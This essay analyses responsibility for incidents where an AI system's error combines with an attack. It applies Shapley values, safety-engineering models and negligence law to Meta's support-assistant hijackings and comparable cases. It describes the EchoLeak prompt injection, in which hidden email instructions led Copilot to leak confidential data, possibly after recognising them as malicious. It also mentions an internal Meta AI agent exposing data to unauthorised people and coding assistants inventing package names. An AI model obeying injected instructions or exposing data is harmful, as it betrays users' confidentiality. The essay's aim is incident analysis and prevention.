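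the sum, over every group S that includes i, of [(s − 1)! × (m − s)! / m!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here s is the number of parties in the group S, and v(S) is the damage the group would have done if nobody else had acted wrongfully. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the probability that party i joins just after the other members of S, and the second is the damage i then adds.

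Ferey and Dehez, who work in law and economics, argue that this rule suits the division of damages because it is the only one that combines four properties. The shares add up to the whole damage. A party that never adds any damage pays nothing. Two parties that always add the same amount pay the same. If an incident causes two harms, each party owes the same total whether a court divides the harms separately or together.

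Their example of three polluters is close to a compound incident. A concentration above 75 units kills the salmon in a pond. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. The first firm and either of the others can together kill the fish, but the two smaller polluters cannot. By the but-for test, the first firm is the only cause. The Shapley value assigns it 2/3 of the damage and each of the others 1/6.

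### One error and several attackers

The sums stay the same if the first polluter is replaced with an AI system's error and the other two with attackers. The example also extends to any number of attackers. In the general case, the harm occurs if the error is present and at least one of n attackers exploits it, and all n do.

The error is a but-for cause, so its degree of responsibility is 1. The harm would depend on one particular attacker only if the other n − 1 were absent, so that attacker's degree is 1/(1 + (n − 1)), or 1/n.

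The Shapley value gives each cause a share equal to the probability that it completes the harm when the error and the n attackers are added in a random order. The harm occurs as soon as the error and one attacker are both present. The error completes the harm unless it comes first, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1), so its share is n/(n + 1). An attacker completes the harm only by coming second, straight after the error. This happens with probability 1/(n + 1) × 1/n, so each attacker's share is 1/(n(n + 1)).

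| Attackers | Degree of responsibility: error | Degree of responsibility: each attacker | Shapley share: error | Shapley share: each attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 1 | 1/9 | 9/10 | 1/90 |

With one attacker, the first measure attributes 100% of the harm to each party, which leaves the puzzle unresolved. The Shapley value resolves it by splitting the harm equally between them. As the number of attackers grows, both measures attribute less of the harm to each attacker, and the error's Shapley share approaches 100%. This makes practical sense because the attackers become more replaceable. If there were nine, the police could have arrested any eight in advance without preventing the harm, but one repair to the software would have prevented it.

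The order of events makes no difference to the Shapley shares. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016), a companion article on injuries that follow one another, shows that a first party whose act does no immediate damage pays the same as the next party. An error that went unnoticed for months therefore counts as much as the attack that used it, whereas Hart and Honoré treated a later, deliberate act as decisive.

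### What the numbers leave out

The error's Shapley share depends heavily on what counts as a single harm. Suppose a company's error lets ten attackers break into one account and cause a loss that any of them would have caused alone. The error's share is 10/11. Now suppose the company makes the same error and faces the same ten attackers, but each breaks into a different account. Each loss then involves the error and one attacker, so the error's share is 1/2 of each loss and of the total. The second pattern is probably closer to the Instagram hijackings.

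People who would have attacked but did not get the chance are also difficult to count. Only one attacker can own a given package name, so there is normally one attacker to count, even if a hundred others would have registered it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the analyst records only who threw, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the analyst also records whose rock hit, it can be 1. Both descriptions are true, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

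Another problem with the Shapley value is that the attacker's share depends on how the companies organise their business. Suppose a harm needed mistakes by both a developer and a deployer, as well as one attacker. If one company plays both roles, it and the attacker each have a share of 1/2. If two companies play them, each of the three parties has 1/3. If each of the four kinds of company that Brinsa lists made a necessary mistake, the attacker's share would be 1/5. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this problem only by not dividing responsibility into shares. It gives every necessary party a degree of 1, however many there are.

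Neither measure accounts for intent. If the nine attackers were instead nine honest customers whose requests happened to set off the same fault, every number in the table would stay the same. Few people would accept that a thief is responsible for only 1/90 of a loss because there were eight other thieves. Chockler and Halpern say they left intentions out deliberately. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that factors in how normal or typical events are, but an attack can be both typical and malicious.

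Ferey and Dehez allow for fault by giving each party a weight. With one error and one attacker, the weights add up to 1, and each party pays the damage multiplied by its weight. Causation barely limits the choice of weights. Under their test of a fair division, nobody should pay less than the damage they would have done alone, or more than the damage they added. In a hijacking with one attacker, neither party would have done any damage alone, so each added all of it. Any division therefore passes, including one that puts the whole loss on Meta or on the hijacker.

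In practice the weights come from a judgement about conduct. Ferey and Dehez illustrate this with an English case from 2001. Mrs Webb, an employee of Barclays Bank, tripped on a badly kept forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The court put the damage from the fall at £53,945, all of which the bank had to pay, and the further damage from the amputation at £112,008. The bank was also a but-for cause of the amputation, since without the fall she would not have been in the hospital's care. The judges assigned 25% of the amputation damage to the bank and 75% to the hospital, which brought the totals to £81,947 for the bank and £84,006 for the hospital. The calculation fits the weighted formula, but the 25% came from the judges' view that the hospital was "much more responsible" for the amputation. A jury that sets percentages of fault for a company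 and a hijacker has to make the same kind of judgement.

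## How safety engineers explain accidents that have an attacker in them

Safety engineers investigate an accident to prevent the next one, so they look for everything that somebody could have changed and rarely assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. A faulty email check needs repair whether a jury would put 5% or 95% of the loss on the company that wrote it. But engineers developed most of their methods for accidents that nobody intended, and some of the assumptions behind those methods don't hold when there is an attacker.

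*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the choice of method affects what an investigation finds. The domino model of the 1930s represents an accident as five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern an individual's faults and actions. An investigator who applied it to the Instagram hijackings would probably look no further than the hijacker. Later models focus more on the organisation.

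### Active failures and latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason divided the failures behind an accident into two kinds, which *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* explains in terms of a "sharp end" and a "blunt end". Doctors, nurses and pilots work at the sharp end, and their mistakes, called active failures, affect safety immediately. Managers, regulators and governments are at the blunt end. Their wrong decisions, called latent failures, weaken an organisation's defences but may do no harm until an active failure occurs. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* counts flawed technological design as a latent failure too. Reason also called these failures latent conditions, a better name because a decision can create a weakness without having been a mistake at the time.

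Meta's faulty email check was a latent condition, since it did no harm until someone other than the account's owner asked for a reset link. The decision to let the assistant start password resets was another. The active failure is harder to identify. The assistant had taken the place of a front-line worker, so the nearest equivalent is when it sent the link. The hijacker's request was not a failure, because it achieved what the hijacker wanted.

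Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, its holes are the barrier's weaknesses, and harm occurs when the holes in every slice line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random and line up by chance, so the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". An attacker can cause harm deliberately, without waiting for the holes to line up by chance.

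### The odds against a persistent attacker

Suppose three barriers protect an account, each fails once in 100 tries, and the failures are independent. The probability that all three fail on the same try is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. The probability of getting through at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

For a million tries, this comes to about 63%. A program can easily make that many tries, which would take a person a long time to type.

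A million honest customers would have the same odds of getting past all three barriers, but one who did so by accident might not notice and would have no reason to do it again. An attacker can record what worked, repeat it and post a video.

Attackers can often succeed in far fewer tries than this. If the system reveals which barrier refused a request, and a gap stays open once someone has found it, an attacker can work through the barriers one at a time. Each takes 100 tries on average, so all three take 300. Many gaps in software also don't open and close at random. A check that never compares two email addresses fails every time, and an attacker who knows this needs only one try per account.

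The calculation also holds only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose each still fails once in 100 tries, but one in 100 of those failures comes from a weakness that all three share. The shared weakness then opens all three barriers 100 times per million tries. Adding the chance of three separate failures gives about 101 successes per million tries instead of one, so the attacker needs only about 10,000 tries for the same 63% chance.

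In theory, an Instagram account could have three barriers against this attack: the location check, the email check and two-factor authentication. Attackers used a VPN to get past the location check, the email check did not work, and many owners had not turned on two-factor authentication. An attacker stopped by two-factor authentication could pick another account.

### Faults and attacks in one diagram

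Engineers have used fault trees since the early 1960s to work out how small failures combine into a large one. The unwanted event goes at the top, and its possible causes branch out below. An AND gate means all the causes beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. Security specialists adopted the same kind of diagram in the 1990s and called it an attack tree.

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) explains that fault trees and attack trees treat probability differently. Suppose an OR gate joins two independent causes with probabilities of 10% and 20%. In a fault tree the result is 10% + 20% − 2%, or 28%, because either may happen by chance. In an attack tree it is 20%, because the attacker is assumed to choose the route more likely to succeed. That figure understates the risk if the attacker can try one route and then the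 other.

An attack-fault tree combines a fault tree and an attack tree in one diagram. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) credits the idea to Kumar and Stoelinga and illustrates it with a drone that crashes into a person. The drone may crash because a rotor is damaged or because its operator loses control of its path. The operator can lose control through a miscalculation or the loss of messages, and an attacker can cause that loss by flooding the connection with traffic. Attack-fault trees can also specify the order of events and describe the attacker's skills and resources, so an analyst can estimate the chance of a successful attack within a given budget. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds countermeasures to the diagram.

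Analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the event at the top of the fault tree. For the hijacking of one account, the set would contain the faulty email check, the attacker's request from a plausible location, and the absence of two-factor authentication. A compound incident is one whose cut set contains both an AI system's error and an attack. This method is close to Wright's test of causation, which also identifies the necessary members of a sufficient set.

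Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods for analysing accidents and attacks together, and concluded that nobody yet understands well how safety and security interact. Their running example is a locked door, which keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire. Account recovery has the same conflict, because a strict email check keeps out strangers but also owners who have lost access to an old address. A tree with "stranger takes over account" at the top would show how to prevent hijackings, but not how many owners those measures would lock out. The trees also assume that their basic events are independent, which is doubtful when one company builds all the barriers to one deadline.

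### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the STAMP model (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) partly because serious accidents can happen when no component has broken. In STAMP, an accident results from inadequate control. Each controller, whether a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It relies on a process model, its picture of the current situation, and may give a dangerous command if that picture is wrong.

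This makes it easy to include attackers. A controller may have a wrong picture of the situation because a sensor has failed or because somebody has lied to it, and it gives the same dangerous command either way. Meta's recovery system sent links as if the person asking owned the account. It needed a way to check whether this was true, regardless of why it might be false.

Engineers use a companion method, STPA, to look for such problems before an accident. They list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, and examine whether each command could do harm if it is given, withheld, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. They then work out what could cause each dangerous case. The security version, STPA-Sec, follows the same steps but includes deliberate acts among the possible causes.

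If analysts had applied STPA-Sec to the assistant before launch, they would have started with the loss of an account to a stranger, and "send a reset link to an address that is not the owner's" would have been an obvious dangerous command. They would not have needed to predict who would ask for such a link, but they would have needed to consider attackers when deciding which scenarios to ignore. A request that a company could expect once a year from ordinary customers may arrive a thousand times a day once attackers know that it works. The method is also laborious because, as Kolb and colleagues note, experts must still do the analysis by hand.

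Investigators who use CAST, a method for analysing past accidents, ask what each person or organisation involved was responsible for, what they did or failed to do that was unsafe, what they wrongly believed, and what the circumstances were.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* presents Comair pilot Paul Nelson's analysis of a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky. The crew of Comair Flight 5191 took off from a runway that was too short, believing they were on a different one. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, so an investigator could have stopped there and blamed the pilots.

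Nelson then asked why the mistake had made sense to them. Construction had changed the route to the runway, and their airport diagram was wrong. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about the changes, but Comair left it out of the flight papers because it trusted the airport's recorded broadcast to include such notices. The broadcast did not include them all. The air traffic controller was tired and doing two jobs, after managers had ignored requests for more staff. The airport had passed its last three federal inspections and believed that compliance made it safe enough. Several organisations had relied on a safeguard that was another organisation's responsibility.

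### The Instagram hijackings under CAST

Meta controlled almost every safeguard that could have prevented the hijackings. The public record is fairly clear about which ones were missing, but much less clear about why.

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the address supplied with the one on file | Meta's engineers | The system sent links to unfamiliar addresses | A bug, according to Meta, but its origin is unclear |
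| Limit what the assistant can do for an unverified person | Meta's product managers | It could start a reset for someone who appeared to be in the right place | Meta wanted it to solve account problems without human staff |
| Test the recovery process with a false address | Meta's testers | Testing did not prevent the launch of a faulty check | Unknown |
| Look for unusual resets | Meta's security staff | Attacks continued for more than six weeks | Unknown, though a successful reset may have looked like a satisfied customer |
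| Two-factor authentication | Account holders, with Meta deciding whether to require it | Many owners had not turned it on | It was optional and takes extra effort |

The missing test is the most striking of these. Testers only had to send a request with an email address that did not belong to the account, which required no knowledge of attackers' methods. They may have assumed the recovery code worked because ordinary password resets had used it for years, or they may have run the test on a different code path. Either would be the kind of wrong belief CAST looks for, but only Meta's records and staff could confirm it.

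Slow detection had a greater effect on the number of victims. An investigator using CAST would look for missing feedback. The early talk on Telegram and the owners' inability to reach anyone at Meta are signs of it. Automated monitoring would not necessarily have made up for this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

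Circumstances at Meta may also have mattered. The abuse came soon after the company had laid off thousands of employees while investing more heavily in AI, according to *this week in security*, which adds that the cause of the failure is unclear. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites a March report that an AI agent inside Meta had exposed sensitive user data to people not authorized to see it. That incident could have prompted a review of what the company's other AI tools could do. Neither fact shows that anyone cut corners on the support assistant.

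According to *this week in security*, Meta went beyond the immediate bug, removing the code path that let the chatbot reset accounts and starting to check its other chatbots for similar problems. This makes a repeat less likely, but none of the reported repairs would help Meta notice the next attack sooner.

### The Microsoft intrusion of 2023

The US government has investigated a case with the same structure much more fully, although no AI system was involved. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group affiliated with the Chinese government, broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

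The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board, a body of officials and private-sector experts that reviewed major cyber incidents, found Microsoft's security culture inadequate even though it did not doubt who the attackers were or that they were skilled.

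The hackers had a signing key from 2016 that let them forge the digital passes that let users into their email. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand in its consumer system, but stopped altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had not yet automated the process, and no alert warned staff that a key was too old.

A consumer key should have opened only consumer accounts. But Microsoft had responded to customers' requests by creating a single list of the keys for both consumer and business accounts, and had not adequately updated the software meant to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, two systems that should have failed separately shared a weakness, and one stolen key could open almost any account on the service.

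The Board examined each safeguard. If Microsoft had kept replacing keys, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old keys, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If it had kept consumer keys out of business accounts, the intrusion would have been much smaller and would not have reached the State Department. If it had looked for passes that its own systems could not have produced, it would probably have stopped or detected the attack. Instead, the State Department discovered the intrusion, using a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service.

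This reasoning could be criticized as hindsight. The MIT notes warn investigators against listing what people "should have" done, since after an accident it is easy to see which precaution would have worked. The Board had a good answer, because it had examined other cloud companies and found that they already had safeguards Microsoft lacked. It also wrote that any one of Microsoft's mistakes "might be understandable", but that together they showed a failure of the company's controls, management and culture.

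*Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), an account by one of the Board's members, calls the decisions that gave security a low priority "a root cause". The MIT notes criticise that term because finding a single root cause gives investigators an illusion of control and usually leads them to an operator's mistake or a technical fault. In this case, Microsoft investigated 46 theories but never established how the hackers had obtained the key. It published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realised that it had no evidence for it, but did not correct the explanation until March 2024. The Board could identify missing safeguards without knowing how the key was stolen, but customers could not be sure that Microsoft had closed the hackers' way in.

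### Investigating an AI agent

None of these methods was made for systems that interpret instructions in ordinary language. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other industries to AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers or email. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors, which come from how people built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and the surrounding code that connects the model to its tools.
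- Contextual factors, which come from the particular task and surroundings. They include unclear requests, excessive permissions and hostile text in a document.
- Cognitive errors, which are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

Their main example is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and make Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. The surrounding code's failure to filter the instructions or block the harmful output was a system factor, and the hostile email was a contextual factor. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for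 the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

Those two errors could need different repairs, and we cannot tell from public information which one occurred. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need complete logs of what the agent read and did, any written reasoning it produced, and a record of changes to the system. The written reasoning may be misleading, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

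Investigators could use the same records to test Meta's claim that its assistant worked properly. If the assistant passed on an ordinary request and the recovery code mishandled it, the assistant may have made no cognitive error. The bug would then be a system factor if the recovery code counts as part of the agent, or a contextual factor if it counts as a tool the agent used. Ezell and colleagues accept that this line can blur and advise investigators to choose the category that best helps them find a fix. That is sensible for engineers, but it means a company cannot use the category to settle who was at fault.

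Investigators also need companies to keep the records long enough. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days. Meta discovered the hijackings 44 days after it says they began, so under such a policy the first two weeks of evidence would have been deleted. In the Microsoft case, the Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier than Microsoft had said, because the company based its date on logs that it normally kept for 30 days.

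The framework goes less deeply into organisations than CAST does. Its list of factors includes poor filtering and excessive permissions but not staff cuts, rushed launches or ignored complaints. An investigator who used it alone on the Meta case could explain how the link reached a stranger without asking why nobody at Meta noticed for six weeks. Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and describe an experiment in which Mylius used language models to suggest causes for a fault tree from incident reports. Such a tree can contain little about management if the reports don't mention it.

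### Does explaining the system excuse everyone?

When an accident is traced to budgets, default settings, management and code, it can seem that nobody in particular did wrong. This is more worrying when there is an attacker, because these methods list a crime next to software bugs and unclear instructions. The MIT notes even tell investigators to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, which may be a fair starting point for Meta's engineers but is plainly false of the hijackers.

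Safety engineers reply that investigation and blame have different purposes. According to the MIT notes, "blame is for the courts" and prevents people from understanding what happened and how to fix it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, similarly say that an industrial accident investigation that aims only to establish the guilt of plant workers will produce ineffective recommendations and miss chances to prevent a repeat.

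This reply is convincing as it applies to the attacker. The email check would still have needed repair if every Instagram hijacker had been convicted. Repairing it does not make the hijackers less guilty, because their guilt depends on what they knew and intended, which a diagram of Meta's safeguards does not show.

The separation is less clear for companies. An investigator using CAST lists each party's responsibilities and then records how it failed to meet them, which is much of what a claimant in a negligence case would want to know. The Cyber Safety Review Board went further by naming Microsoft, comparing it unfavourably with its competitors and recommending that its chief executive hold senior officers accountable for improving security.

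A system explanation can shift blame to other people as well as reduce it. It made the Comair pilots' mistake easier to forgive by drawing attention to the people who had given them a wrong diagram and left a tired controller to work alone. It can also explain a decision without justifying it. After an outage, Microsoft had an understandable reason to stop replacing keys, but that did not excuse leaving the 2016 key in use two years later.

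## When a crime by someone else ends a careless party's liability

To make a company pay, a victim must show more than missing safeguards. They must also persuade a court that the company owed them protection, and the company will argue that a criminal did the damage. Courts heard that argument many times before the first attacks on chatbots, in cases about unlocked doors, escaped prisoners and stolen cars, and they accept it less often than many people would expect.

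### What a negligence claimant must prove

The victim must first show a duty of care. People have to take reasonable care that their own activities don't injure others, but they usually have no duty to protect a stranger from somebody else. Much of the argument in these cases is about which of these rules applies.

The victim must then show a breach, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by its size, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

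B < P × L

Suppose a company can test its account-recovery process for $1,000. There is a 5% chance that the process has a fault the test would catch, and that fault would cost users $1 million. The expected loss without the test is $50,000, so a careful company runs the test. Criminals increase both the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L), because a fault that thieves are looking for will do more damage than one that only honest customers encounter.

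Causation has two parts. The first is factual and usually means the but-for test, which a compound incident passes by definition. The second, traditionally called "proximate cause", limits how far liability extends. According to Open Casebook, a site for legal teaching materials, the name is misleading because the issue is whether the defendant should answer for the injury, not whether the defendant caused it. The victim must also have suffered a kind of damage that the law compensates.

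*Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* identifies two powerful defences for a negligent defendant when the immediate wrongdoer is a criminal. One is that the defendant had no duty to take active steps to protect anybody, and the other relies on the criminal's own act. It says first-year law students tend to sympathise with the defendant and want to hold a mugger responsible, but not the party who was "merely" negligent.

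### The American rules

An intervening act is something a person does after the first party's mistake that helps cause the harm. It is called a superseding cause if it frees the first party from liability. American courts often take their rules on this from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it.

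Section 442 of the Second Restatement, published in 1965, lists six considerations. A court asks whether the harm differs in kind from what the carelessness would otherwise have caused, whether the intervening act looks extraordinary in hindsight, and whether it arose independently of the situation the careless party created. It also asks whether another person's act or failure to act was involved, whether that person did wrong, and how badly. In the Instagram case, a stranger taking over an account is a predictable result of a missing email check, which favours the victims. But the hijackers acted deliberately and criminally, which favours Meta. Section 442 doesn't assign weights to the considerations, so it could support either side.

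Later sections are more definite. Section 448 normally treats a crime as a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity for it. This is close to Hart and Honoré's view that a free and deliberate act takes over as the cause. But section 448 makes a wide exception for a defendant who realised, or should have realised at the time, that the opportunity might arise and that somebody might use it to commit a crime.

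Section 449 removes the defence altogether if the likelihood of the third person's act "is the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent", even if that act is a crime. The Michigan Supreme Court quotes the section in full in *Johnston v. Harris*. Without this rule, a burglar's crime would excuse a night watchman who slept through it, so he could never be liable for failing to prevent a burglary, which is what he was there to do.

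Two cases about unlocked property had different outcomes. In *Aune v. Oregon Trunk Railway* (1935), a railway had left empty, unlocked box cars on a siding, and homeless travellers who gathered in them burned down the plaintiff's buildings. The Oregon court held that an ordinarily careful person would not have foreseen this. It added that, even if the railway had been negligent, section 448 of the first Restatement would have protected it. In *Johnston v. Harris*, a mugger had waited for an elderly tenant in the dark, unlocked entrance of a Detroit apartment building. The Michigan court allowed the tenant's claim against the landlord because robbery is one of the main reasons for lighting and locking such an entrance.

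California, where Meta and OpenAI are based, follows the same approach. A 1977 appeal ruling held that a third person's act does not relieve a careless party of liability if that party could reasonably have foreseen the act. The ruling, quoted by the legal research service Alexi, relied on the state's leading case, *Vesely v. Sager*.

The Third Restatement drops the word "superseding". Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful, whoever else contributed. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. According to Open Casebook, the two Restatements lead to much the same conclusions.

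The legal scholars Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, accept that section 19 is almost too obvious to need stating. If Owen gives his car keys to Duncan, whom he knows to be drunk, and Duncan runs somebody over, any court would call Owen careless. They are more concerned about courts reading section 19 together with section 34 and with section 37, which covers people who did not create the risk. They think this combination amounts to liability for "negligent enabling", and they propose a framework that they believe fits the decided cases better.

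The tests in both Restatements, like Hart and Honoré's exception for familiar opportunities, depend on how broadly one describes the risk. No rule sets the right level of detail. It helps to ask what danger the missing precaution was meant to prevent, since a defendant who should have taken that precaution cannot easily claim the danger was a surprise.

### An unlocked house, an island and an empty cinema

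British courts have reached similar results by paying more attention to duty. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for about two hours to fetch wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the householder's wife had asked him to shut it. A thief walked in and took jewellery and clothes. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable. Leaving the door unlocked was careless precisely because a thief might enter, so the thief's entry did not excuse him.

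*Lamb v Camden* (1981) shows the limit of that reasoning. A council's workmen broke a water main, and the water damaged the foundations of a house. The house stood empty until squatters moved in and wrecked it. The owner could not recover the cost of the squatters' damage from the council. The duty to take care when digging near water pipes is meant to prevent flooding and subsidence, not to keep out squatters.

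In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the owners of a yacht alleged that seven young offenders had damaged it while escaping from a training exercise on an island after the officers in charge went to bed. Assuming these facts were true, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the Home Office could owe the owners a duty because its officers had control of the boys. Lord Diplock limited the duty to people whose property was near enough to be at special risk during an escape. Lord Reid thought the careless party would remain liable only if the later human act was very likely, not merely foreseeable.

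The defendant won in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal that English courts also follow. Littlewoods had bought a disused cinema and planned to demolish it. Young people got in and lit a fire, which spread to neighbouring buildings. People had tried to start fires there before, but neither Littlewoods nor the police knew about those attempts. The House of Lords held that the company did not have to guard the building day and night against a danger it did not know about.

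Lord Goff's speech in that case states the British position most clearly. There is no general duty to stop other people from deliberately causing harm, but a duty can arise if the defendant has taken responsibility for protecting the victim, as the decorator had, or has control over the wrongdoer, as the Home Office had. It can also arise if the defendant creates a source of danger that others may be expected to set off, or knows that intruders are creating a danger on its property and does nothing.

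Meta resembles the decorator more than the cinema owner. Littlewoods owned a neighbouring building and had never agreed to look after the victims' buildings. Meta controlled access to each user's account and introduced a new way to get in.

### Cars without immobilisers

Courts have long been reluctant to blame car owners for what thieves do. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a motorist who had left the key in her car owed no duty to a person the thief then hit. Reviewing that decision a year later in *Richardson v. Ham*, the court explained that an owner usually has no reason to expect a thief to drive badly, and that it would be odd to make owners more liable for thieves than for people who borrow their cars.

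*Richardson* came out differently because bulldozers attract curious people who don't know how to control them. The owners had left a bulldozer unlocked overnight, and young men started it, could not stop it, and abandoned it. It ran downhill through people's homes. The court held that the owners should have taken care to prevent this.

The litigation over Kia and Hyundai cars raises similar questions about a manufacturer. For about a decade, the two affiliated companies sold millions of cars in the United States without an engine immobiliser, an electronic lock that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Canada had required immobilisers since 2007. By the 2015 model year, they were standard on 96% of other manufacturers' models in the United States, but on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models. From 2021, videos on TikTok and YouTube showed how to start the cars with a USB plug,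 and thefts rose sharply. By February 2023, the federal road-safety regulator had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

Owners sued over their stolen cars, and cities sued over the cost of policing the thefts and the danger to the public. The companies replied that their cars met federal safety standards, which did not require an immobiliser, and blamed the thieves and the people who spread the videos. In November 2023 James Selna, the federal judge overseeing the combined cases, allowed most of the cities' claims to continue. He did not accept at that stage that the thefts were a superseding cause. Such a ruling assumes that the claimants' allegations are true, so the cities still had to prove their case.

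The companies settled with owners. In December 2025 they also agreed with 35 attorneys general to put immobilisers in all future cars they sell in the United States and to offer free hardware to protect many existing ones.

The car thefts closely resemble the Instagram hijackings. In both, a mass-market product lacked an anti-theft check, and videos taught strangers how to exploit the gap. An immobiliser has hardly any purpose except to stop thieves, so the carmakers could not easily call theft an unexpected result of leaving it out.

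The car cases differ from Meta's in two important ways. The carmakers chose to sell cars without immobilisers, whereas Meta says it meant to have an email check and a bug defeated it. The car thefts also led to deaths, and negligence law protects people from physical injury much more readily than from the loss of an account.

### A claim against Meta

A victim of the hijackings would have a good answer to the superseding-cause defence. The email check existed to keep strangers from receiving reset links, so a stranger's request was the hazard that made leaving it out dangerous. Under section 449, it would not matter that nobody had attacked this assistant before. Meta would not need to have known who the attackers were, just as the decorator did not need to know the thief.

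Meta also knew about the general danger from the attorneys general's letter of March 2024. It is less certain what Meta knew about the specific fault before 31 May, when it says it discovered it. If a user's complaint or an internal alert had revealed the fault earlier, Meta would have looked worse for each day it kept the system running after that. The victim's case does not depend on such earlier knowledge, because section 448 also covers what a defendant should have realised.

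Meta has better arguments that it was not negligent. A bug does not prove negligence, since careful programmers also make mistakes. Meta could cite the location check and the two-factor authentication it offered to everyone as evidence that it took security seriously. A claimant would reply that the obvious test costs almost nothing, which is a strong argument under Hand's formula. To answer it, Meta would need to show that it ran such a test and explain why the test missed the fault.

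Duty and damage could be harder for the claimant to establish. American courts disagree about whether general negligence law requires a company that holds personal data to protect it from thieves. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals had stolen the data of about 62,000 employees of a medical group and used it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the employer had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it without adequate security, and that the crime did not end the employer's duty because data theft was within the scope of that risk. Georgia's highest court, by contrast, declined in 2019 to recognise a duty to protect personal information from negligent disclosure, in a case about a spreadsheet that a state employee had emailed by mistake.

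Many courts also refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and the court in *Dittman* had to find a way around that rule. The relevant volume of the Third Restatement covers only physical and emotional harm, so sections 19 and 34 apply to a lost account only by analogy. Someone who earned a living through Instagram might have a large loss that the law does not compensate. If an intruder published a user's private messages, the user would have to prove serious distress.

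Meta's terms of use are a further obstacle for its own users. However, courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the AI system, according to an analysis by lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

A court would therefore be unlikely to dismiss such a claim because a criminal was involved, though it might well do so because of the kind of loss, leaving a careless company free of liability.

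### A claim over an invented package

Suppose a programmer falls victim to slopsquatting after following a coding assistant's advice. The model's developer could not plausibly claim it had no warning, because Spracklen and colleagues published their measurements in 2024 and a developer could repeat them cheaply.

It is less clear that the developer should have expected the crime. Churilov's study suggests that attackers register very few of the names that models invent. By Lord Reid's standard, a crime that rare is not "very likely" in any individual case. But a developer's model answers millions of requests, so the chance that some user will install a malicious package is much higher than the chance for any one name. Under Hand's formula, a court would count the total loss that a precaution could prevent across all users, and looking up package names takes little effort.

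The developer could also argue that the main reason to avoid inventing packages is that the code won't run, and that malware is a side issue. But Section 449 requires only that the crime be "one of the hazards" that made the conduct careless, and since 2024 it has been hard to deny that malicious registration of invented package names is one of them.

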